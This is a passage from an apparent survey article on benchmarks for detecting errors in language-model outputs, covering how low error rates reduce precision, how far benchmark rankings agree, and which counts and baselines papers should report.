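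The texts may explain part of GPT-4's reluctance to flag errors on ReaLMistake. Its recall on MEDEC isn't published, but its accuracy sets a minimum. GPT-4 gave the right flag for 608 of the 925 notes. Even if it cleared all 450 correct notes, it must have caught at least

608 − 450 = 158 errors

which is a third of the 475. On fact-checking and answerability in ReaLMistake, neither version of GPT-4 caught more than 13% of GPT-4's errors. MEDEC's errors were planted by people, so a tendency to miss the kinds of error that GPT-4 itself makes would fit both results. The different prompts could also have contributed.

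Extended reasoning is a plausible cause of o1-preview's false alarms, since GPT-4 also rejected more correct bracket traces in BIG-Bench Mistake when it reasoned about each step. Recall and specificity for o1-mini, the other reasoning model tested on MEDEC, would help check this, but the paper reports only its accuracy. Running GPT-4 and o1-preview on both benchmarks with both prompts would be a more direct test.

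### When errors are rare

In all five benchmarks, more than half of the test texts are faulty. Errors may be much rarer in everyday use, which lowers precision.

Suppose a hospital runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,000 notes, of which 5% contain an error. On MEDEC, the model caught 62.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 21.8% of the correct notes. At those rates:

- Of the 50 faulty notes, it flags about 31 and misses 19.
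- Of the 950 correct notes, it wrongly flags about 207.

Only 31 of the 238 flags (13%) are correct, so staff would have to review nearly eight flagged notes for each real error they found.

The next table shows the percentage of flags that would be right at different error rates. Doctor 1's figures are estimates, because the published results cover only part of the test set.

| | 51% faulty, as in MEDEC | 20% faulty | 5% faulty | 1% faulty |
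|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 42 | 13 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 62 | 28 | 7 | 2 |
| Doctor 1 | 80 | 48 | 16 | 4 |

At an error rate of 5%, even the doctor's flags would mostly be wrong. For half of Claude's flags to be right at the same recall, its specificity would have to rise from 78% to about 97%.

The calculation assumes that recall and specificity would be the same in a real hospital as on MEDEC. They might differ, because people planted MEDEC's errors and over half its test notes come from exam questions. The doctors might also have flagged fewer notes if they had expected fewer errors.

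When errors are rare, accuracy can also favor a detector that never flags anything. If 5% of notes were faulty, such a detector would have an accuracy of 95%, compared with about 77% for Claude. Balanced accuracy would stay at 50% for that detector and 70% for Claude.

A ranking by F1 can reverse when the share of faulty answers changes. At detecting errors in GPT-4's fact-checking answers in ReaLMistake, Llama 2 70B has an F1 of 70 and GPT-4-0125 has 21. If only 5% of the answers were faulty, the same recall and specificity would give Llama 2 70B an F1 of about 9 and GPT-4-0125 about 18. The estimate for GPT-4-0125 is rough because it depends on an average of less than one false alarm per prompt.

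### Do the benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Scores on different scales could still be useful if the benchmarks ranked the detectors similarly. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The largest overlap is in the results that Zhang and colleagues collected for their process reward model, GPRM. They list scores on both PRMBench and ProcessBench for 13 other detectors. They don't report the correlation between the two sets of scores, but it is 0.84 when calculated from their figures. The original paper gives two conflicting PRMBench scores for one of the 13, Skywork-PRM-7B, and using the lower one raises the correlation to 0.90.

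The two benchmarks agree strongly given how differently they were built, but much of that agreement comes from the gap between weak and strong detectors. Among the seven detectors that score above 60 on PRMBench, the correlation falls to about 0.5.

The correlation is also weaker between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, which contains solutions by leading models of 2025. It is 0.64 for the seven detectors with scores on both. With so few detectors, a change in one or two positions could change these figures considerably.

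Even when two benchmarks rank detectors in the same order, the gaps between their scores can differ greatly. o1-mini is ahead of GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench, 3 on MEDEC's sentence task and 2 on PRMBench. The two sizes of GPRM are within 1.5 points of each other on PRMBench and ProcessBench. On Agent Error Bench, where the detector has to find the earliest mistake in an AI agent's work, the larger one scores 54% and the smaller one 47%.

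There is less evidence about how models rank across subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o nearly tie on PRMBench, at 66.9 and 66.8, but Gemini scores 21 points lower on MEDEC's sentence task. Some of that gap may arise because Gemini has difficulty giving the right sentence number. None of the studies discussed so far ran the same set of recent models on all five main benchmarks, so it is still unknown how well the rankings agree across subjects.

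Scores from different benchmarks are easier to compare when the subtask and metric are the same. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli have detectors find the first error in ProcessBench, PRMBench and MR-Ben, and score the results on all three with the ProcessBench F1. Any remaining differences between the benchmarks must then come from their texts and labels. But used this way, PRMBench no longer tests whether a detector can judge every step, which was one of its main purposes.

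### What a paper should report

The most useful figures are the four counts behind every yes-or-no score: faulty texts flagged, faulty texts missed, correct texts flagged and correct texts passed. Readers can use them to calculate accuracy, precision, F1 and balanced accuracy, and to estimate what precision would be if a different share of the texts were faulty.

A single score, even a well-chosen one, is not enough to show how often a detector's flags are right. GPT-4's balanced accuracy of 82.4% on SummEdits could come from 95% recall and about 70% specificity, or from 70% recall and about 95% specificity. If 5% of summaries were inconsistent, about 14% of its flags would be right in the first case and 41% in the second.

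The benchmark papers report their results in varying detail. Tyen et al. and Zheng et al. report accuracy separately for faulty and correct texts, and Kamoi et al. report precision, recall and the error rate. Ben Abacha et al. report recall by error type for only two of their nine models, and Laban et al. report only balanced accuracy for SummEdits.

For localisation, a paper should also report how many faulty texts the detector flagged with the right location, and how many it flagged with the wrong one. These counts distinguish a detector that misses errors from one that detects them but can't locate them. For corrections, the score should cover every faulty text, including those the detector missed, with a separate count of correct texts that it changed.

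Every results table should include the scores of a detector that always flags an error and one that never does. These baselines matter even for a composite score such as PRMBench's, which combines the F1 for wrong steps with the F1 for right steps. Song and colleagues added the F1 for right steps because a model's bias towards one verdict can distort the F1 for wrong steps. But about 85% of the steps in PRMBench are right, so if the two parts had equal weight, a detector that never flags an error would score about 46, close to Math-Shepherd's 47.0.

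Finally, a paper should give the exact model version, the full prompt, the number of runs and how it combined their results. It should also report separate counts for wrong verdicts and for answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.
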